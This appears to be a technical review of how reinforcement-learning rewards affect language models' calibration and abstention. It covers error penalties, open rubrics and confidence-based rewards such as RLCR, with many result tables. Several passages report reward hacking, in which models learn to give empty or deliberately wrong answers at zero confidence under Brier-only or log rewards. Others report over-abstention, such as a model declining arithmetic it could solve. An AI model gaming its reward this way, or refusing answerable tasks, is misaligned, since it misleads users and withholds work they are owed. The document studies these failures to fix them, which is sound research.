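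Model size has no consistent effect on abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better. Reasoning models can also abstain often. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on 63% of the plain SimpleQA questions in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. OpenAI's training evidently made it strongly inclined to abstain, whatever rewards it used.

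### Calibration on practised and unpractised tasks

The most detailed before-and-after calibration results come from the RLVR runs that Damani and colleagues used as a baseline for RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, in separate runs on HotpotQA and on math problems from the Big-Math dataset. The reward was right-or-wrong, plus a bonus for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

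The HotpotQA run included many questions that the model couldn't answer from the text provided. Answering normally requires two relevant paragraphs. The researchers removed one of them from a third of the training questions and both from another third. The answer key didn't change, so a model that pointed out the missing evidence scored 0. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, and the results don't include abstention rates, so these runs test only how training affects confidence.

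| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

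According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration". The table supports this only for tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the tasks it was trained on, calibration error fell by about a third in both runs. But AUROC fell too, so the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Results for individual datasets show why the error can fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. These are for the HotpotQA-trained model.

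| Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.5% → 12.4% | 0.81 → 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8% → 38.6% | 0.49 → 0.61 |
| GPQA | 39.5% → 39.5% | 0.51 → 0.60 |
| HotpotQA with evidence removed | 30.4% → 46.0% | 0.59 → 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8% → 62.2% | 0.37 → 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 73.5% → 80.1% | 0.22 → 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% → 90.8% | 0.00 → 0.09 |

In every row, accuracy and ECE after training add up to about 100%. A model that reports 100% confidence in every answer would produce exactly this pattern, and constant confidence also gives an AUROC of 0.50. The trained model gives nearly the same confidence for every answer, so its ECE mostly reflects how hard the test is, and it looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA and badly calibrated on SimpleQA.

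If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, the drop in ECE on HotpotQA came entirely from higher accuracy. The model's average confidence before training was then its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93%, and training raised it to about 100%. Accuracy rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the 7-point rise in confidence widened it, so ECE fell by only 16 points. If confidence had stayed at 93%, ECE would have fallen further, to about 0.30.

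On the six other datasets, accuracy rose by less than one point and confidence again rose by about 7, so the gap widened. This qualifies the claim that binary rewards harm calibration, because in this run the model became slightly more confident everywhere, but its ECE rose only where accuracy improved little or not at all.

The Big-Math run includes an even clearer case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 90.6% and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.05, so the model was well calibrated by that measure. But its AUROC was 0.47, which means that, if anything, it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

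The increase in error on unpractised tasks was much smaller when Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |

OLMo-2's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 45 points, and its calibration error fell by almost as much. Qwen3-8B was already good at the task, so training changed neither number much. Both results fit a reward that raises accuracy where it can and leaves confidence roughly unchanged.

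### How the researchers asked for confidence

The 7-point rise in Qwen2.5-7B's confidence may not come from the reward at all, because the researchers didn't ask the two versions for their confidence in the same way. They prompted the untrained model to analyse its confidence and then state it as a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They gave the trained model its training prompt, which didn't mention confidence. After it answered, they added the start of a sentence about its confidence "as a number between 0 and 100" and let the model complete it.

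In an additional test, Damani and colleagues gave the trained model a longer prompt that told it to write out what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. With this prompt, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, compared with 0.46 under the original procedure and 0.40 for the untrained model. The apparent harm to calibration disappeared. The prompts still weren't identical, so this doesn't prove that training had no effect, but the evidence for harm in this run depends on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence.

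One SimpleQA question in the paper is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The untrained model answered Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and the trained model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. Both models guessed with high confidence, so right-or-wrong training changed little on this question apart from which wrong name the model gave.

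There is also evidence that reasoning can improve calibration. Damani and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) for the finding that introspection and slow thinking can help reasoning models do this. They also cite a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues, which found similar benefits from introspection but also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident. Both results are consistent with the argument about the reward, which allows confidence to move in either direction.

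The results may differ partly because the models reasoned about different things. In *AbstentionBench*, the models used their additional tokens to work on the problem and abstained less. In the additional test by Damani and colleagues, the longer prompt directed the model to look for weaknesses in its answer. The average HotpotQA response grew from 92 to 224 tokens, and ECE fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. A model has more chances to find something that looks like a solution when it spends longer looking for one, and more chances to find a reason for doubt when it looks for mistakes. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

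### Agents that predict their own success

Calibration matters in practice for an agent that carries out tasks, because an agent that expects to fail can ask for help. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prospective Hindsight* that standard training ignores this expectation. An update based only on outcomes treats an expected success the same as a lucky one, and an expected failure the same as a surprising one. This is the agent version of the result that stated confidence doesn't affect the right-or-wrong reward.

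After the model had acted, but before a checker had scored the result, it was asked whether its action would succeed. It could predict success, predict failure or say it was uncertain. Because the question came after the action, the model couldn't hand the task back if it predicted failure, so the experiment tests self-assessment but not abstention.

Their main measure is the overconfident-failure rate, the share of predicted successes that turn out to be failures. They report it for the first and last five steps of training, on science questions and on tasks that require tools.

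| Task | Training method | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Standard | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Science questions | Double weight on wrong predictions | 73.2% | 23.9% |
| Tool use | Standard | 77.7% | 40.7% |
| Tool use | Double weight on wrong predictions | 76.6% | 33.6% |

With standard training, the overconfident-failure rate fell by about half on both tasks, although nothing in the training rewarded accurate predictions. Better task performance alone could explain the drop, because an agent that always predicts success has an overconfident-failure rate equal to its failure rate. The share of all predictions that were wrong supports this explanation. On science questions, it fell from 70.9% to 35.2% and stayed close to the overconfident-failure rate, as it would if the agent nearly always predicted success.

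SDPO, the standard method in these runs, is one of a family of methods that train the agent to imitate a copy of the model that is given information from after the action, such as a reference answer. The runs show what can happen when training leaves out the agent's expectations, but they don't isolate the effect of binary reward, because SDPO isn't a pure right-or-wrong reward.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the problem by doubling the weight of attempts where the prediction and the outcome disagreed. On science questions, this lowered the final overconfident-failure rate by about 10 points relative to standard training, while average validation accuracy rose by only one point. But giving extra weight to failures, whatever the agent had predicted, worked almost as well, with a rate of 25.0%. On tool use, the rate was 39.3% with that alternative, 36.3% when the extra weight was added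 at random, and 33.6% with the full method. The evidence that the predictions themselves help is modest.

The agents were sometimes underconfident. In a longer task, where a personal agent acted over several turns, the most common mistake was predicting failure when the agent went on to succeed. An agent with that tendency would ask for help it didn't need.

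## Charging for errors or paying for abstention

Deducting points for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, and the size of the penalty determines when it should. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −L and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the success probability p is above the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score of an answer under four penalties.

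| Error penalty L | Threshold t | p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty for an error is 3 points and abstain if it is 9. The OpenAI preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is a misprint, since its own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, although the instruction is to answer only above 75%.

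A scorer can get the same result by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score gives 1 − t, 0 and −t. Dividing by 1 − t then gives the error-penalty scores of 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t).

For example, suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 60 − 30 = 30. With a credit of 0.75 points per abstention, it scores 60 + 22.5 = 82.5, which converts to the penalty score as (82.5 − 75)/0.25 = 30. The same conversion applies to every model's score, so both rules rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe the rule as a credit, because the 75% in "abstaining earns 75%" is also how sure the model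 has to be to answer.

The more wrong answers a grader accepts, the larger the penalty must be to discourage guessing. If the grader accepts a fraction FP of wrong answers, a guess that is sure to be wrong has a negative expected score only when the penalty exceeds FP/(1 − FP). This threshold is about 0.54 for a grader that accepts 35% of wrong answers and about 2 for one that accepts 66.8%. With the second grader, such a guess would still have a positive expected score if each error lost one point.

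An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less. The model should therefore abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + L), the ratio of these two losses. Chow's rule for classifiers already used the same comparison in 1970.

Exams have also deducted points for wrong answers. Besides the SAT and JEE, the preprint lists India's NEET and GATE, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the AP and GRE. Deducting a quarter of a point makes a blind guess among five options worth zero points on average, since L = 1/4 gives t = 1/5. These exams explain the marking in their instructions, so candidates can work out when to guess.

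### Open rubrics

Researchers have often deducted points for hallucinations without telling the model, which then has to guess how cautious to be. No single model can score best at every value of the hidden penalty L unless it is always right, because caution that raises a model's score when L is large lowers it when there is no penalty.

An open rubric states the penalty for errors, so the model doesn't have to guess it. One version in the preprint instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and lists the points for each outcome. For t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess, as in an exam. A single model can then do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

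In the preprint, behavioral calibration means that a model answers when its probability of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. An evaluator can check this by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

Stating the rule also removes the need to agree on the right penalty. The ideal penalty depends on the question and the user, since an invented weight limit for a lift usually does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. But if the question states the threshold, the grading is objective even when the threshold is arbitrary or random.

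The second part of the proposal is to add these instructions to benchmarks that developers already use, such as SWE-bench. The coding agent from earlier had a patch with a 28% chance of passing the tests. With a stated penalty of 1 for a failed patch, submitting it would score 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 on average, so the agent would do better to report failure.

### The open-rubric experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings. (The instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but give the same total cost, $2,778.56.)

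The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check.

In the closed-rubric condition, the models saw only the question, and the researchers scored the same answers at each penalty. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt also stated the credit for abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score Kalai and colleagues report without the check, then with it.

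| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score when each error loses a point. The difference between the two closed columns is the share of wrong answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 right answers and avoided about 19 wrong ones. GPT-5 lost 7 and avoided 30, Grok 4 lost 13 and avoided 32, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3 and avoided 10. A deduction of slightly more than half a point per error would therefore be enough for the check to raise all four models' scores, even if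 the prompt never mentioned the deduction.

Stating the rule also made the models' own behaviour fit the scoring better. At L = 1, Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy because the prompt told it to guess.

The open results at L = 0 come from a different check. Abstaining could not earn anything there, so the researchers asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose slightly instead of falling, which shows that choosing between two answers helps a little. It doesn't show that a check which makes a model abstain can raise its accuracy.

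At the larger penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, which is worse than always abstaining. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but they didn't abstain enough. The check improved their scores at both penalties.

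An open rubric also helps cautious models at L = 0. For example, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini (21.8% to 20.2%) once the prompt included the scoring rule. A model that abstains by default therefore loses less on a benchmark when the prompt includes an instruction to guess.

The experiment didn't retrain any model. It shows which method would rank higher under a given score, but not whether developers would respond to the score or whether their models would then hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain only when the prompt includes a penalty, and keep guessing otherwise.

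A company could add the penalty to the prompt when it deploys a model. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach, which leaves the model unchanged. The prompt asks the model to report its confidence, states the payoffs, and instructs it to be truthful and humble.

### Three-valued rewards in training

Developers can also use these scores as training rewards. The earlier GRPO group of eight responses had two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. With rewards of +1, −1 and 0, respectively, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. A correct answer has an advantage of 1.25/0.83 ≈ +1.51, an abstention +0.30 and a wrong answer −0.90. The table shows how these advantages depend on the penalty.

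| Error penalty L | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 9 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |

At L = 1, training makes abstentions more likely because only a third of the attempts in this group succeeded, which is below the threshold of a half.

The penalty also lets the model learn from questions it can't answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, it learns nothing from a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions. With a penalty, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. But even with a penalty, a model that never abstains in training can't learn to abstain.

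Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which in GRPO has the same effect as 1 and 0. The other version was scored the same way, except that it earned 0 for abstaining. They tested both versions on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

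| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

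This is better evidence about the reward than a comparison of models before and after training, because both versions used the same algorithm and training questions. The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four settings and increased wrong answers in three, even though accuracy rose in all four. With the three-valued reward, the models abstained on 37% to 69% of questions and gave far fewer wrong answers.

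The models' accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, but they avoided 3 to 8 errors for each right answer they gave up. With a penalty of one point per error, this is worthwhile.

The extra abstentions were mostly on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them. Both models are small by current standards, so it isn't clear how large these effects would be in a frontier model.

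### How much abstention is too much

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so if abstaining earns a, the threshold for answering is p = (1 + a)/2. These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
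|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

A higher reward for abstaining produced more abstentions and fewer errors, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of +0.5 encourages too much abstention and that 0 works best. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also scores an abstention as 0. Whether a model abstains too much depends on what an abstention is worth to the user. If it is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

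The study's clearest case of over-abstention came from R-Tuning, a supervised training method. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, made "I don't know" the correct response if none was right, and trained the Llama model to imitate the correct responses. Training on factual questions made the model decline arithmetic that it could do. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. With the three-valued reward, the model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

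Abstaining on nearly every question can also be reasonable. MuSiQue's questions require several steps of reasoning over different facts. Without documents, the Qwen model originally answered 7.9% of them correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. After three-valued training, it abstained on 91.1%, answered 3.6% correctly and got 5.3% wrong. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error, it scored −1.7 per hundred questions, slightly worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

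A reward with only two values can also train a model to abstain, if "I don't know" sometimes earns the higher one. Wei and colleagues tried this by giving the Llama model +1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, and −1 for any other response to them. On the remaining questions, only a correct answer earned +1. Across the four question sets with documents, wrong answers fell from 47.7% under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward to 38.3%, and the model abstained on 11.7%. Under the three-valued reward, 18.8% of answers were wrong.

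Adding the same knowledge labels to the three-valued reward didn't help. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because they worked out the labels once, before training, and the model's knowledge then changed. The three-valued reward doesn't need the labels, because each group of responses shows how often the current model succeeds.

### One model for every threshold

A model trained with a fixed penalty learns one level of caution. To make that level adjustable, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the open rubric to train a model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each mathematics problem, they picked a random threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

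The trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and often solved fewer problems than a model trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and switched to a reward based on the model's stated confidence.

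*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reproduces this failure and offers a more specific explanation. When a group has only two kinds of outcome, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of it, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

In a group with one attempt and seven abstentions, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The average push towards answering is 2.65 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that the attempt is correct, so it is positive when p is above 50%. In such groups, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, even if the prompt states a threshold of 90%.

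The proposed method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The lone attempt then has an advantage of 0.875 if it is correct and −0.875L if it is wrong. Its average advantage is 0.875 × (p − L(1 − p)), which changes sign at the stated threshold.

A 90% threshold requires a deduction of 9 points for a wrong answer, and a 99% threshold requires 99. The size of the scores affects how far the weights move in training, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, solves this because a wrong answer then never loses more than 1 point. The rescaling doesn't change a test-taker's best strategy. RLEC starts with the large penalties to teach the model to abstain, then gradually shifts to the small ones to keep training stable.

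The researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a fixed penalty, or with the method of Wu and colleagues, hardly changed.

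So a single small model can learn to respond to a stated threshold. This is evidence against an argument from a related project, Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty on the grounds that one model lacks the capacity to handle them all. But RLEC's control is imprecise. A user who asks for 90% reliability gets about 81% on average across these benchmarks.

### Published scores that deduct for errors

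Some developers and evaluators have started to publish scores that deduct points for errors. The net score that Kalai and colleagues cite, which subtracts one point per error, comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). The index for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also penalizes errors.

A net score sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than the usual threshold of 0, but not right for every use. For example, it is too lenient for a question about a lift's weight limit, and may be too strict for someone who wants ideas to check.

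The SimpleQA results above show how much a net score can change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four models on the plain questions, at 0.37, but ranks second by net score on the same answers, at 0.07, because it abstained on about a third of the questions while the others answered nearly all of them. When the prompt stated the deduction, the others answered more cautiously, and Claude Opus 4.5 came last in net score, with 0.14 to GPT-5's 0.18 and Grok 4's 0.22. Its second place therefore depended on the other models not being told that they would lose points for errors.

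## Rewarding a stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

When a model abstains, a user learns only that its success probability p fell below some threshold. If the model instead answers every question and states its confidence q, users with different needs can each decide which answers to rely on. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, trains a model to answer this way.

### The reward, step by step

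The prompt asks the model to write its reasoning, then a final answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally q. A checker compares the answer with the reference. With a = 1 for a correct answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R(q, a) = a − (q − a)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
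| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

At a stated confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one, so a model that always states 0% gets no extra reward for being right.

Damani and colleagues sample 32 responses to each question, train with GRPO, and add a reward for following the required format. They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change they think may help the model learn from examples of extreme miscalibration.

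### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

Suppose the model has settled on an answer that has probability p of being correct. Its expected reward for stating q is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the model's probability of being correct and q is the confidence it states. This is highest only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly, which earns p² on average. With p = 0.3, a model that states 30% earns an average of 0.09, while one that states 100% earns 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40.

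An honest model's expected reward, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct. If it thinks a birthday has a 40% chance of being 30 September and a 30% chance of being 15 June, its expected reward is 0.16 for the first date and 0.09 for the second.

The second property depends on the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This is −0.21 at p = 0.3 but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0%. When Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

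RLCR also changes how much the model gains from improving. If p rises from 10% to 20%, the expected reward rises by 0.03, and if p rises from 80% to 90%, it rises by 0.17. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both improvements raise it by 0.10. So RLCR rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong, which could slow learning on a difficult training set.

### Why the logarithmic score can fail

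The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. If correctness and the score have equal weights, the reward is 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average.

| Success probability | Honest reward, Brier version | Honest reward, log version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
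| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average when p is below about 0.65. The log version still rewards honest confidence, but it also gives the model an incentive to answer uncertain questions wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues showed this with a game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, an invalid option, with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier version predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the log version answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect.

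On HotpotQA, the log version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's prompt may also have helped the model find the exploit, but the failure can occur without such a hint. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) included the log score in the reward for mathematics problems. Their prompt didn't offer a way to avoid answering, yet the model often ended up stating extremely low confidence and refusing to answer.

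A general condition explains the difference between the two scores. Let the reward be λa − S(q, a), where λ is the weight on correctness and S is the penalty from a proper scoring rule. If p rises slightly and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The accompanying change in q has no first-order effect, because q = p is already the best report. The term in brackets is the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong, when the stated confidence is p. If this difference never exceeds λ, a more likely answer never has a lower expected reward than a less likely one.

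For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a weight of 1 on correctness is enough. For the logarithmic score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − p)/p). This is 2.2 at p = 10% and 4.6 at p = 1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed weight on correctness can offset it for every p.

Limiting the stated confidence q to a range such as 1% to 99% fixes the problem, because the extra penalty can't exceed ln 99, or about 4.6. Wu and colleagues use a log-based reward with such a limit. Rearranging their formula shows that it gives correctness exactly the minimum weight needed and divides the whole reward by that weight, which keeps rewards between −1 and 1.

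The Brier version also fails if correctness has too little weight. With λ = 0.5, an honest model earns p² − 0.5p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer again earns more. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) likewise argues that correctness must have more weight than the scoring rule.

### One reward for every threshold

The RLCR reward is also an average of the abstention credits from the previous section. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and the model answers only when q is above t. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average score is

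∫₀^q a dt + ∫_q^1 t dt = aq + (1 − q²)/2.

The first integral covers the thresholds at which the model answers, and the second covers those at which it abstains and collects t. As shown earlier, the RLCR reward equals 2aq − q², so the average score is

½(1 + R(q, a)).

For example, an answer with a stated confidence of 60% is kept at thresholds below 0.6. If it is correct, it earns 0.6 from those thresholds and 0.32 from the abstentions above them, for a total of 0.92. Its RLCR reward is 0.84, and (1 + 0.84)/2 = 0.92. If it is wrong, it earns only the 0.32 from the abstentions. Its RLCR reward is then −0.36, and (1 − 0.36)/2 = 0.32.

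Adding 1 and halving doesn't change which response earns the most, so maximising the RLCR reward also maximises the average score over all thresholds.

Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over thresholds after their attempt to train with thresholds in the prompt failed. Each response is then scored at every threshold, and the developer picks one after training.

Their 4-billion-parameter model used abstention better than GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. When allowed to abstain instead of answering everything, the small model improved its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Because this measure compares each model with itself, it doesn't show that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.

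Other weightings of the thresholds give other proper rewards, and Tan and colleagues identify which are "weakly non-hackable". A reward qualifies only if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. The equal-weight log reward fails this test because 1 + ln q falls without limit as q approaches 0.

### Results against classifiers and ordinary training

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward and with several ways of adding confidence estimates to a model trained with that reward. Two of these use a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. Another uses a linear probe, which needs less computation and estimates confidence from the first model's internal activations. The simplest uses the average probability that the model gave to the words of its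 answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA.

| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With a classifier trained on log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| With a classifier trained on the Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
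| With a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| With the probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the right-or-wrong reward. On the other datasets, RLCR's accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9%. The calibration term therefore lowered accuracy by at most about a point, and RLCR had the lowest ECE in both settings without needing a second model.

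An ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, though this was less than half the error of the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward.

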